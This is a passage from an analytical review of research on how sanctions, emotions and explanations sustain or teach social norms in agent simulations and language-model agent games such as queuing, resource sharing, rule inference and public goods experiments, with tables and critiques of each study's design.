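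In the simulation, guilt alone kept a norm in force and made the agents better off. But every agent already had the norm and gave it the same weight, so the simulation doesn't show how a norm begins.

### Queue-jumping in *Noe*

The agents in *Noe* react to themselves and to one another. In the simulation, 400 agents move between their homes and a grocery store that serves eight customers per step. Each agent loses one point of health per step, regains health from food, and dies if its health reaches zero. The norm is to queue. An agent that jumps the queue gets food sooner but makes the others wait longer, and those who see it respond with negative emotions.

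The researchers compared four societies. Obedient agents always queue, and agents in the "anarchy" society push in whenever they can't get food. Sanctioning agents learn from earlier reactions to keeping or breaking the norm. *Noe* agents do this too, but also take account of their own emotions, other agents' emotions and the likely consequences of each choice. Each society ran ten times for 3,000 steps, with these average results:

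| Society | Norm kept | Deaths | Health of survivors | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55 | 79 | 8.95 |
| Anarchy | 22% | 82 | 80 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169 | 86 | 2.55 |
| *Noe* | 99% | 54 | 79 | 8.95 |

*Noe* agents kept the norm from about step 100, while the sanctioning society took about 1,500 steps to learn it. The sanctioning society also had twice as many deaths as the anarchy society. Agents that learned early to queue waited while others pushed in front of them, and many starved. A norm that only some agents follow can be worse for those agents than no norm. The sanctioning society's short queues and good health are largely due to these deaths, which left fewer agents to share the store.

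The *Noe* society had almost the same deaths, health and waiting time as the obedient society. The agents' emotions therefore helped only by getting them to queue, and did not make queuing faster.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from emotion, because *Noe* agents also consider the consequences of their choices. The penalty is 500 points for death and 1 point for a violation or a negative emotion. The researchers attribute the deaths in the sanctioning society to its agents' failure to consider severe consequences. Isolating the effect of emotion would have required a society whose agents consider consequences but have no emotions.

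The result also did not carry over when Tzeng and colleagues adapted this emotion model for their simulated pandemic, where the emote society was the least healthy of the four that enforced the norm.

The paper's title refers to robustness as well as emergence, but the experiment does not disturb an established norm, for example by adding free riders as Villatoro and colleagues did. It shows only that compliance remained high under unchanged conditions. The *Noe* agents reached near-full compliance at about step 100, but the curves are moving averages over 100 steps, so the agents may have been queuing almost from the start. They had the norm in a built-in list, and the published payoffs attach a negative emotion to breaking it.

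The payoffs include no fine for pushing in, so emotional reactions, together with the agents' foresight, were enough to get them to follow a rule they already had.

### Moods that evolve under punishment

In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) let evolution determine what a bad mood makes an agent do. In their simulation, 100 agents start with a shared stock of 1,000 units of food, which regrows in waves of 0 to 20 units per step, averaging 10. Each agent uses 0.1 units of energy per step, dies when its energy falls below zero, and produces a slightly mutated copy of itself when it has more than 10 units.

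An agent's mood is a single number that goes up or down in response to signals such as hunger, recent gains or losses of energy, and the sight of neighbours losing energy to punishment:

new mood = (old mood + α × sum of (signal × weight)) × β

amount eaten = usual amount + mood × eating weight

Here α sets how strongly signals affect mood, and β sets how much of the mood carries over to the next step. A third equation uses mood in the same way to adjust how much consumption an agent tolerates in others. All the weights start at random and agents inherit them, so the program does not fix in advance whether a hungry agent should eat more or less.

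In the competition condition, agents influence one another only by eating from the same stock. In the punishment condition, each agent also looks at what the previous ten agents ate and punishes any that took more than it tolerates. The target loses 0.6 units of energy and the punisher 0.06. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times for 2,000 steps.

Under competition, hungry agents evolved to eat more. Populations grew while food was plentiful, then depleted it and collapsed. Under punishment, agents evolved to eat less when they were losing energy and when they saw others being punished. In a society that punishes greed, losing energy is often a sign of having eaten too much, so eating less avoids the next punishment, even though an agent short of energy needs food.

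Anagnou and colleagues plot the population only for the runs in which agents evolved to punish a lot and conserve the stock, so the plots show that punishment can prevent a collapse but not how often it does. The surviving populations stayed very small because punishment wasted so much energy. Each act destroyed 0.66 units, as much as one agent used in nearly seven steps, and the regrowing food could feed at most about 100 agents.

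Anagnou and colleagues say that a norm exists only if similar populations can settle on different behaviours. Their punishing populations did. The variance of average consumption between them was about 19 times that between the competing populations, which all became as greedy as possible. The limit on eating came from the agents' tolerance, which evolved along with their appetite, whereas researchers chose the queue in *Noe*. These agents have no expectations about one another, however, so this is a norm only in a weaker sense than the one used here.

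Once agents respond to a bad mood by eating less, an angry signal that lowers their mood could in principle replace punishment. In a test of the link between mood and behaviour, artificially raising every agent's mood for 200 steps at a time made agents eat more and punish more on average, though some populations reacted differently. Because the amount eaten depends linearly on mood, lowering an agent's mood should make it eat less.

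No agent in the model can send a mood signal, and the researchers leave the evolution of such signals to later work. They suggest that some agents might evolve to ignore the signals, while others might use them to discourage rivals from eating. In the competition runs without punishment, selection favoured agents that ate more when things went badly. A population that replaced punishment with angry signals might therefore gradually evolve to ignore them. Occasional real punishment might be needed to keep the signals effective.

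Jaffe's *Evolution of Shame as an Adaptation to Social Punishment* defines shame in its simulation as whatever makes an agent behave more prosocially after others have punished it, so shame cannot arise where nobody punishes.

### Anger in the enforcer

Elster's account also explains why people punish even though doing so usually means giving something up. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested this motive with language-model agents and people. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another and could then give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Only some participants first rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were.

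Rating their feelings about doubled participants' odds of punishing. The effect was larger in three of the four models than in people, and about the same in the fourth, OpenAI's o3-mini. People who reported their emotions also punished more than people who solved a maths problem on the same kind of grid, so filling in a grid does not by itself explain the result. The models produce their ratings on request, and these numbers need not reflect anything like a feeling. All four models are now outdated, so newer ones may react differently.

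Emotion led to more punishment in this experiment, whereas the mood simulation suggested it might lead to less. Reporting emotions also made participants less sensitive to the price of punishing. This could help a group in which everyone leaves punishment to others, but it could waste resources, as the students in Valencia did when they could punish one another but not talk.

### Guilt without a punisher

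Guilt might do better on its own if it could spread where nobody imposes fines. In the model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round and mutual defection earns nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Some agents defect in the first round, lose points to guilt and then cooperate. Agents with private guilt do this whatever their partner feels. Agents with shared guilt feel it only if their partner feels guilty too, and they give up a small part of their score to find out.

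If guilt costs 2 points and checking the partner costs 0.1, the payoffs over ten rounds are:

| Agent | With a partner of the same kind | With a partner who always defects and feels no guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Private guilt | 7.0 | −11.0 |
| Shared guilt | 6.9 | −1.0 |
| No guilt, always defects | 0 | 0 |

A defector earns 18 points from a partner with private guilt and nothing from one with shared guilt. Private guilt therefore dies out when everyone can meet everyone else, while shared guilt can spread if agents lose few points by checking and about as many points from guilt as from cooperating. If they lose far fewer points from guilt than from cooperating, agents that feel guilty but keep defecting do better.

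Shared guilt still needs a material sanction. An agent that shows no guilt gets no cooperation and so loses 18 points. Private guilt carries no such sanction, but it survived when agents met only their neighbours, especially in networks where a few agents had many connections. There, guilt-prone agents formed clusters and cooperated mainly with one another. Some of the cooperation did not come from emotion, however, because on a grid with higher benefits from cooperating, agents that always cooperated and never felt guilt often took over.

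In *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018), the benefit of guilt also depends on how partners respond. Agents sometimes defect by mistake, and a partner who receives no apology stops cooperating for good. Guilt-prone agents apologise, at a cost, and accept apologies from others. A faker can apologise too and then defect again, but it gains only 2 points before it must apologise again. A sincere agent gains 1 point in every later round, or nearly 20 points if the game is expected to last 20 rounds and no further mistakes occur. An apology that costs more than 2 points can therefore deter fakers but not sincere agents. Guilt evolved most easily when partners met many times, apologies were not too expensive and guilt was hard to fake. But a population of defectors always remained stable, so a few guilty agents could not convert it.

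Most of these models specify from the start which actions are wrong. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to letting emotion create the pattern of behavior. Its agents lose reward when they believe they have harmed someone else, so they need no rule about what to do. They cooperated better than other learning agents in three versions of the stag hunt, a game in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

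In a stag hunt, a hunter who expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Guilt only has to lead the agents to expect cooperation from each other, and self-interest can then sustain it. In the public goods game, each player gains by withholding even when everyone else gives, so guilt would have to influence the players in every round.

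## Agents that learn the rule from sanctions they see and explanations they receive

In *Noe* and in the simulated pandemic, the rule was already written into the agents' programs, so enforcement only had to make agents follow it. A newcomer to a real group also has to find out what the rule is. Suppose a new housemate, Dana, watches Ana fine Ben for his dirty pan. Dana learns something about how the flat works without paying a fine. A sanction informs everyone who sees it, so agents that can use the information may learn a rule without being sanctioned for every mistake themselves.

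### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement-learning agents that start without any rule. They move around a grid and can zap one another with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Whenever one agent has another in range, a zap counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these choices, as if through gossip.

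From this record each agent trains a *classifier*, a neural network that looks at what a potential punisher saw and predicts whether the group would disapprove. The prediction determines a bonus, which the agent receives on top of its ordinary rewards:

| What the agent does | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Zaps when the classifier predicts disapproval | +α |
| Zaps when the classifier predicts approval | −β |
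| Does not zap | 0 |

The bonus rewards agents for punishing in line with the group, which removes the second-order free-rider problem by assumption. It does not reward compliance, so agents comply only because they learn that the group zaps those who don't.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In the first, 16 agents live among 384 berry sites and can replant a site in red, green or blue. Half the agents get 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other, while the other half prefer green in the same way. Berries of a colour grow faster the more sites have that colour, with a chance of 0.0000025 × (number of sites of that colour) per site and step. If all agents eat equal shares of what grows, this gives:

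| Field | Berries per step | Points per step |
|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All red or all green | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The group therefore has to agree on a colour. It also has to get its members to plant, because eating always brings them more reward. In the second game, agents eat apples that grow faster if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey if it only eats, so free riders are easy to spot.

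The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm and beam but had no classifier or bonus. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and report the scores as curves. With the classifier, the most common berry colour covered more than half the field on average, and agents earned more in both games. These earnings are net of losses from zaps and exclude the bonus.

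The agents improved by changing whom they punished, not by punishing less. Agents that free-rode or planted the wrong colour became more likely to be zapped than those that planted the dominant one, so each agent could learn from its own losses which behaviour was safe. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, where a zap that matched the classifier earned the same reward as an apple.

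### Bandwagons

At the start of training, agents plant and zap almost at random. If they happen to zap green planters slightly more often than red ones, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonus rewards agents for repeating it. Agents then zap green planters more consistently, fewer agents plant green, and the pattern grows stronger. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

The bandwagon effect amplifies whichever rule came first, even a poor one. In some runs the group settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. By the arithmetic above, an all-blue field is worth more than twice as much as an even mixture, but a third less than an all-red one. Other agents would zap one that tried to switch the group to red, so a mediocre rule can block a better one. Vinitsky and colleagues add that in other games the same mechanism might select only harmful or unfair norms.

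The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn "zap grey agents" but not a rule about something an agent did a minute ago. In an earlier version, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid looking like free riders, so the researchers changed the colouring to stop this.

In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they had observed themselves earned more than the comparison agents, but less than agents that learned from public sanctions. When the classifier kept training throughout the same game, earnings rose quickly and then fell, so in the main experiments Vinitsky and colleagues stopped its training after 50 or 100 million steps. They suggest that earnings may fall because the classifier gets no more examples of a behaviour's punishment once that behaviour disappears, and so forgets the rule. Enforcement in Axelrod's metanorms game also decayed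 once violations became rare.

### Inferring rules without any sanctions

An agent can also learn a rule from what others refrain from doing. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, left punishment out of their experiments. Their agents assume that everyone follows some shared set of rules while otherwise pursuing their own interests. If someone passes up something they would want, a rule is a likely explanation.

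The agents live among apple trees beside a river. Apples are worth 1 point each and grow more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or neither. The program lists 68 possible rules, from "don't take apples on someone else's land" to "don't move while facing east". Each agent starts with a 5% belief in every rule and revises it with Bayes' rule:

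new odds = old odds × (probability of the observed action if the rule holds ÷ probability of the action if it doesn't)

The agent expects others to choose an action with a probability proportional to e^(value of the action), and breaking a rule costs 1 point of value. Suppose Dana watches a neighbour stand next to an apple on someone else's land. To keep the sum small, let the neighbour have only two options, taking the apple or walking on, and ignore the future:

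| | Value of taking | Value of walking on | Chance of walking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule against taking | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Rule against taking | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 50% |

If the neighbour walks on, Dana's odds are multiplied by 0.50 ÷ 0.27 = 1.86. They rise from 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1 to 19, to about 1 to 10, a belief of 9%. After ten such observations the belief reaches 96%. Dana follows a rule once the belief is at least 95%, and so leaves other people's apples alone. If the neighbour then takes an apple, the odds are multiplied by 0.50 ÷ 0.73 = 0.68 and the belief drops to just under 95%. Seeing the neighbour walk on once more brings it back above the threshold.

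The example also shows that compliance is evidence of a rule only when the agent would have gained by breaking it. If there is no apple, the neighbour is equally likely to walk on with or without the rule, so Dana learns nothing from this.

### How fast newcomers learn, and what they get wrong

In one experiment, a newcomer who joined three experienced agents following five rules learned most of the rules within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents need when they learn by trial and error. The comparison favors the Bayesian agents, because they start with a list that includes the correct rules and a model of how the world works, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start from raw images.

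The newcomer also learned false rules. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, which amounts to about four correct rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules were variants of real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% polluted, so the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when pollution is above that level.

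The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a rule that farmers must pay their cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the map to pay and often failed, so the newcomer's belief in the rule averaged only 40% after 300 steps. If nobody reacts to a missed payment, it looks the same whether the farmer broke a rule or no rule exists. Anger from the cleaner would have shown the newcomer that the rule was still in force.

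Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan let agents die and replaced them with newborns who knew no rules. A ban on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the cleaners' duty to clean the river disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a newborn cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

To test whether agents can agree on rules from scratch, the researchers put three learners together without any experienced agents. Each followed a random selection of rules, chosen in proportion to its beliefs and redrawn every 15 steps. When one agent happened to follow a rule, the others took its behaviour as evidence for that rule, and within 300 steps all three believed firmly in the same few rules. Many of these were pointless, such as "Don't move while facing east", which became a norm in 6 of 13 runs, going by the shares the paper reports. The bandwagon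 appears even without sanctions, because these agents lose value whenever they break a rule they believe in, even a pointless one.

The three learners started with the same weak belief in each rule and came to differ only through what they tried and saw, so the experiment does not show what happens when people with firm but opposite rules meet. Bayes' rule suggests that neither side would change its mind if both were certain, as the experienced agents were, because no evidence can change a belief held with probability 1.

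### Explaining a violation

An agent that is sanctioned learns that it did something wrong but gets no chance to explain itself. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) let violators give their reasons. Their agents decide whether a phone should ring. Callers want an answer, but people nearby may want quiet. Calls can be urgent or casual, and they come from family, friends, colleagues or strangers. The owner may be at home, at a party, in a meeting, in a library or in an emergency room.

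Each agent keeps up to 30 if-then rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring". It learns the value of each rule from rewards, and a genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining and randomly altering successful ones. The rules that supported an action also serve as its explanation.

Suppose Ben's phone rings in a meeting because the call is urgent. Ana has a rule against ringing in meetings and penalises him if he gives no reason. If he explains, she checks whether she has the rules he relied on. If she shares his rule about urgent calls and values it more than quiet meetings, she accepts his explanation and drops the penalty. Otherwise she penalises him anyway, and he lowers his estimate of those rules.

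Agrawal and colleagues compared agents that explain their actions with otherwise identical agents that don't, over eight runs of 10,000 steps. Three of the four societies they simulated contained a single type of agent: selfish agents care only about their own payoff, considerate agents only about other people's, and pragmatic agents weigh everyone's equally. The fourth mixed all three types. *Goal satisfaction* is the payoff of everyone involved, weighted by how much the agent cares about each person. *Cohesion* is the share of actions that the people affected regard as complying with the norms.

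| Society | Goal satisfaction without → with explanations | Cohesion without → with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 1.21 → 1.94 | 56% → 89% |
| Selfish | 1.10 → 1.55 | 49% → 68% |
| Considerate | 0.97 → 1.93 | 70% → 77% |
| Mixed | 1.12 → 1.76 | 58% → 78% |

Agents with a fixed set of rules did much worse in every society, at about 0.7 for goal satisfaction and 27% for cohesion.

Part of the gain comes from how the simulation counts payoffs. A neighbour in a library loses 1 point when a phone rings without an explanation and gains 1 point when it rings with an explanation the neighbour accepts. If the phone rings for a casual call from a friend, the owner and the caller gain 0.5 points each, so with one neighbour the total is 0 without an explanation and 2 with an accepted one. Keeping the phone silent would earn 0.5 under the ordinary library payoffs. An accepted explanation therefore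 makes ringing the better action, although the noise is the same. Accepted explanations also raise cohesion directly, since the neighbour now regards the ringing as compliant.

The selfish society shows this most clearly. Explanations didn't change its norms, which were to ring for urgent calls and ignore casual calls from strangers, but goal satisfaction rose by 41% and cohesion by 19 percentage points. Much of that gain must have come from neighbours penalising the same behaviour less often once they knew the reason for it.

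In the pragmatic society, explanations changed the norms. Without them, six norms emerged, covering urgent calls, calls from family, friends or colleagues, and calls at home or in an emergency room. With them, a single norm emerged, to always ring, and 91% of agents adopted it. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the caution of the agents without explanations to harsher penalties from neighbours. But "always ring" makes no exception for libraries or meetings, which people who value quiet might not consider an improvement. The agents seem to have used explanations to justify dropping the old restrictions.

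The agents also reached about the same cohesion after 3,000 steps (74%) as those in an earlier system, Poros, whose agents reveal all the circumstances of a violation instead of the rules behind it. Knowing that a call was urgent may therefore be enough, as long as listeners can judge for themselves what follows from it. As in the simulated pandemic, the agents are always honest, so Ben never claims that a casual call was urgent.

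### How much is cost and how much is information

The three designs split the work of a sanction differently:

| Study | What a violator loses | How others learn the rule | Why agents comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Time, and 10 points after a second zap | Every zap is public | To avoid zaps |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Nothing imposed by others | Others' compliance and violations | Built-in cost of breaking a believed rule |
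| Agrawal and colleagues | Payoff from neighbours' reactions, unless they accept the reason | Their own rewards and neighbours' verdicts | Payoffs, their own or other people's |

In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents comply only because of the penalty. But all agents could inflict the same penalty, and they punished at least as often with the classifier as without it, so the improvement came from knowing whom to punish. For Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, the effect comes entirely from information, but only because the researchers supplied the motive to comply. Agrawal and colleagues come closest to showing that information can replace some of the punishment, since explanations reduced the penalties while outcomes improved.

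To isolate the effect of a fine's size, researchers need agents that know the rule in advance. Cheang, José and Sichman did this in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, with five learning agents that harvest a shared resource. A central regulator sets a limit on consumption, and each agent can see the limit and the size of the fine before it acts. The researchers multiplied the fine by 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. With the two larger fines, agents sustained a higher level of total consumption and learned more steadily. The size of the fine therefore matters when agents know the rule, although the regulator was still learning to set the limit, which may have affected the results.

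*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty constant and varies what the agent knows. It places a newcomer in a simulated café, library or similar place with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as leaving only by the left door or never moving on two consecutive turns. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the rule. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and then has to complete tasks without breaking it. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of tests when it had to infer the rule and in 91% when it was told the rule. So about 47 points of its 56-point shortfall came from not knowing the rule, and about 9 from failing to follow a rule it knew. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate when inferring the rule, at 55%.

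Agents learned even less from penalties alone. Li and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learners for a million steps under each rule. One type completed all its tasks when violations and collisions carried no penalty, but only 11% when they did. It may have learned that doing very little was the safest way to avoid penalties.

The language models could see every sanction, but they learned mainly from the ones they received. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all when others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents must keep their distance from other groups, although it had seen 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this. It dropped this belief only after it was penalized itself. The Bayesian newcomer would have used such evidence at once. Human participants said they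 had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

A severe sanction can also carry almost no information. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed difficult exam questions in a group with a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If a newcomer broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." The newcomer lost the valuable help of their reasoning and got no hint about what it had done wrong. Newcomers that only remembered past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, while those with a separate component that compared messages and looked for the norm did much better.

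When Wynn and colleagues also gave the group meaningless habits, such as scattering a triangle symbol through the text, newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, even when this lowered their score. Components that attended to sanctions copied somewhat less. Li and colleagues tried a similar distraction on eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, with red crosses marking each violation. The model never mistook the meaningless habit for the rule, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. The models and tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results fit the Bayesian newcomer's nine false rules. Rules are hard to tell from habits by watching behavior alone, and visible sanctions help newcomers distinguish them.

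## Costly punishment among language-model agents

In laboratory experiments, people contributed more when they could be fined, although fining often wasted money. Language-model agents have no money to lose, and the tokens they play for are only numbers in a prompt. Researchers have tested whether punishment still works on them, first in the games economists use with people and then in simulated towns and markets.

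### A choice between two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven copies of one model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups. Both groups multiply their members' contributions by 1.6 and share the result equally. In one group, members can then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gives the recipient 1 token or takes away 3. The agents cannot talk, and the program reshuffles their labels every round, so they cannot build reputations.

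Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. Both totals include a separate allowance of 20 tokens for sanctions.

| Agents | Contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
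| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed as much as people did, but they mostly rewarded one another, whereas people mostly punished. Models that reason at length before answering (the o1 and o3-mini series) contributed less. One o1-mini agent wrote that giving nothing maximised its own payoff.

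A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four. Average earnings should therefore equal 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution − 4 × the average number of tokens spent on punishment. GPT-4o's agents never punished and earned almost exactly what this formula gives. Llama's agents would have earned about 51 tokens without punishment but earned 47, so they must have spent roughly one token each per round on punishment. As a result, they earned no more than GPT-4o's agents despite contributing five more tokens.

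It is unclear how much the sanctions contributed to cooperation. Agents chose their own group, so models that were already cooperative may have been more likely to join the one with sanctions. Joining did not ensure full cooperation, since o3-mini at medium effort always joined but gave only about half its tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, and all the models they used are now outdated. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarises a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games and their rates of cooperation differed by a factor of 48.

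### Fines that the prompt leaves out

Teo compared the game with and without punishment, using six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Four agents play ten rounds of the standard game, in which each token put in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. In the punishment version, they can anonymously assign one another up to 10 points each, at the same prices the students in Valencia paid.

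| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra points received per extra token given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

When people can punish, their final contributions rise by about 12 tokens. The models' contributions fell at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. The models had less to gain because, without punishment, their contributions stayed level or crept up, while people give less each round. That could explain why punishment would raise the models' contributions only slightly, but not why their contributions fell.

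At three of the model sizes, agents punished the more generous agents. At 1.5 billion parameters, each extra token an agent contributed brought it 0.62 more punishment points, which took away another 1.9 tokens. In some human societies, free riders also punish generous players, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge does not explain the pattern here, because the punishment points an agent received in one round hardly correlated with those it gave in the next.

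The largest model punished low contributors, as people usually do. For each token an agent gave, it lost 0.6 tokens after its share of the return, but at this model size it also avoided 0.25 punishment points, worth 0.75 tokens. Giving was therefore slightly more profitable than withholding, but contributions still did not rise.

The prompts Teo reprints suggest a reason. None of those that ask for a contribution mentions the punishment stage. They list only what everyone gave and what the agent earned. If that is all the agents saw, a fine appeared at most as an unexplained drop in earnings, and agents had no way to know that giving more would prevent it. The experiment therefore shows little about how these models respond when they know they can be fined.

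The size of the drop is also uncertain. Teo tried four names for the same points, and at 14 billion parameters final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens for "points" to 10.7 for "punishment". That difference is twice the largest effect of adding punishment. At 7 billion parameters, agents gave 16.0 tokens when the points were called a "fee", slightly more than without punishment. The program also treated any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish.

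### Punishers by instruction

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, told their agents whom to punish. Eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, dine in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the expensive meal pays off for one diner at the others' expense. After each meal, agents can scold one another, at a cost to both sides. Each agent's prompt assigns it one of four strategies from a 1992 model by Boyd and Richerson:

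- *Easy-going cooperators* order the cheap meal and never punish.
- *Reluctant cooperators* order the expensive meal until someone punishes them.
- *Punishers* order the cheap meal and punish those who don't.
- *Moralists* do the same, and also punish anyone who fails to punish.

The moralists enforce a metanorm, as in Axelrod's second game. After each of ten dinners, an agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and adopts the other's strategy with this probability:

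1 ÷ (1 + e^(own score − other's score))

An agent that is 3 points behind switches 95% of the time, and one with an equal score switches half the time.

| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Model sets the cost of punishment | Target loses 3 times what the punisher pays | Target loses 6 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators take over | Punishers and moralists coexist | Moralists take over |
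| 3 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Punishers and moralists coexist |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can reproduce the evolution of cooperation in Boyd and Richerson's model. But the prompt fixed each agent's strategy, the model followed it without error, and a formula determined how successful strategies spread. The language model influenced the outcome mainly in the two runs where the researchers let it set the costs. Reluctant cooperators won both, which suggests that the model set the penalty of a scolding too low to offset the benefit of the better meal.

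The runs also do not show whether the metanorm helped, because every starting mix included moralists and there is no comparison with punishers alone. Once the reluctant cooperators are gone, moralists and punishers earn the same and switch at random, so in a population of eight, chance can decide which of them remains. Each cell of the table is a single run.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

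Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let agents write their own rules and compared the results with those of rules found by an automatic search. Six copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and the program multiplied the pooled contributions by 1.5 and shared them equally. Each token an agent spent on punishment took 3 from its target. Every ten rounds the program eliminated the poorest player, leaving two at the end.

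In the deliberating groups, agents could propose rules every ten rounds and voted on them without debate. In the other version, a search program wrote rules before the game, tested them in simulations and revised them 30 times. The best rules were for agents to contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token punishing someone who had given less, and announce that they would contribute fully.

None of the 30 deliberating groups proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Only ten of those groups played the public goods game, though. Ten others played on a grid where agents could attack or steal, and ten traded goods with no means of punishing anyone. According to the breakdown by run, 29 of the 30 groups adopted a penalty for the system to impose, such as an automatic deduction (the text says about half). The program did not carry out these penalties.

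Niranjani and colleagues scored each group by its wealth and survivors, minus a deduction for tokens spent on punishment. They also changed the multiplier without adjusting the evolved rules:

| Multiplier | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, the pool returns less than the agents put in. The evolved rules still made everyone contribute, so each agent received 7.5 tokens per round instead of keeping 10. The deliberating agents could see the multiplier and did better.

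Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the evolved rules' advantage to punishment, but their scores suggest that agents hardly used it. Because of the eliminations, the average player takes part in only 30 of the 40 rounds, so a group that always contributes everything scores 0.475. The evolved groups scored almost exactly that, so there was probably almost nobody to punish. Either the instruction to contribute or the threat of punishment could have produced this result, and the researchers did not test them separately.

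The scores also show that agents without rules did punish. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributing neither creates nor destroys wealth, so only punishment can reduce a group's total. Groups without rules ended up with about 13% less wealth than they would have had without punishment, compared with 2.5% less under deliberated rules. The deduction in the scores of the groups without rules matches their loss if they spent about 2.4% of their tokens on punishment. The paper lists the punishment measure as zero in every public goods run, which cannot be right.

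These agents could already punish without a rule, and doing so had made them poorer, so a group that declined to require more punishment may have made a reasonable choice. Niranjani and colleagues instead think self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members.

### Fines in a simulated town

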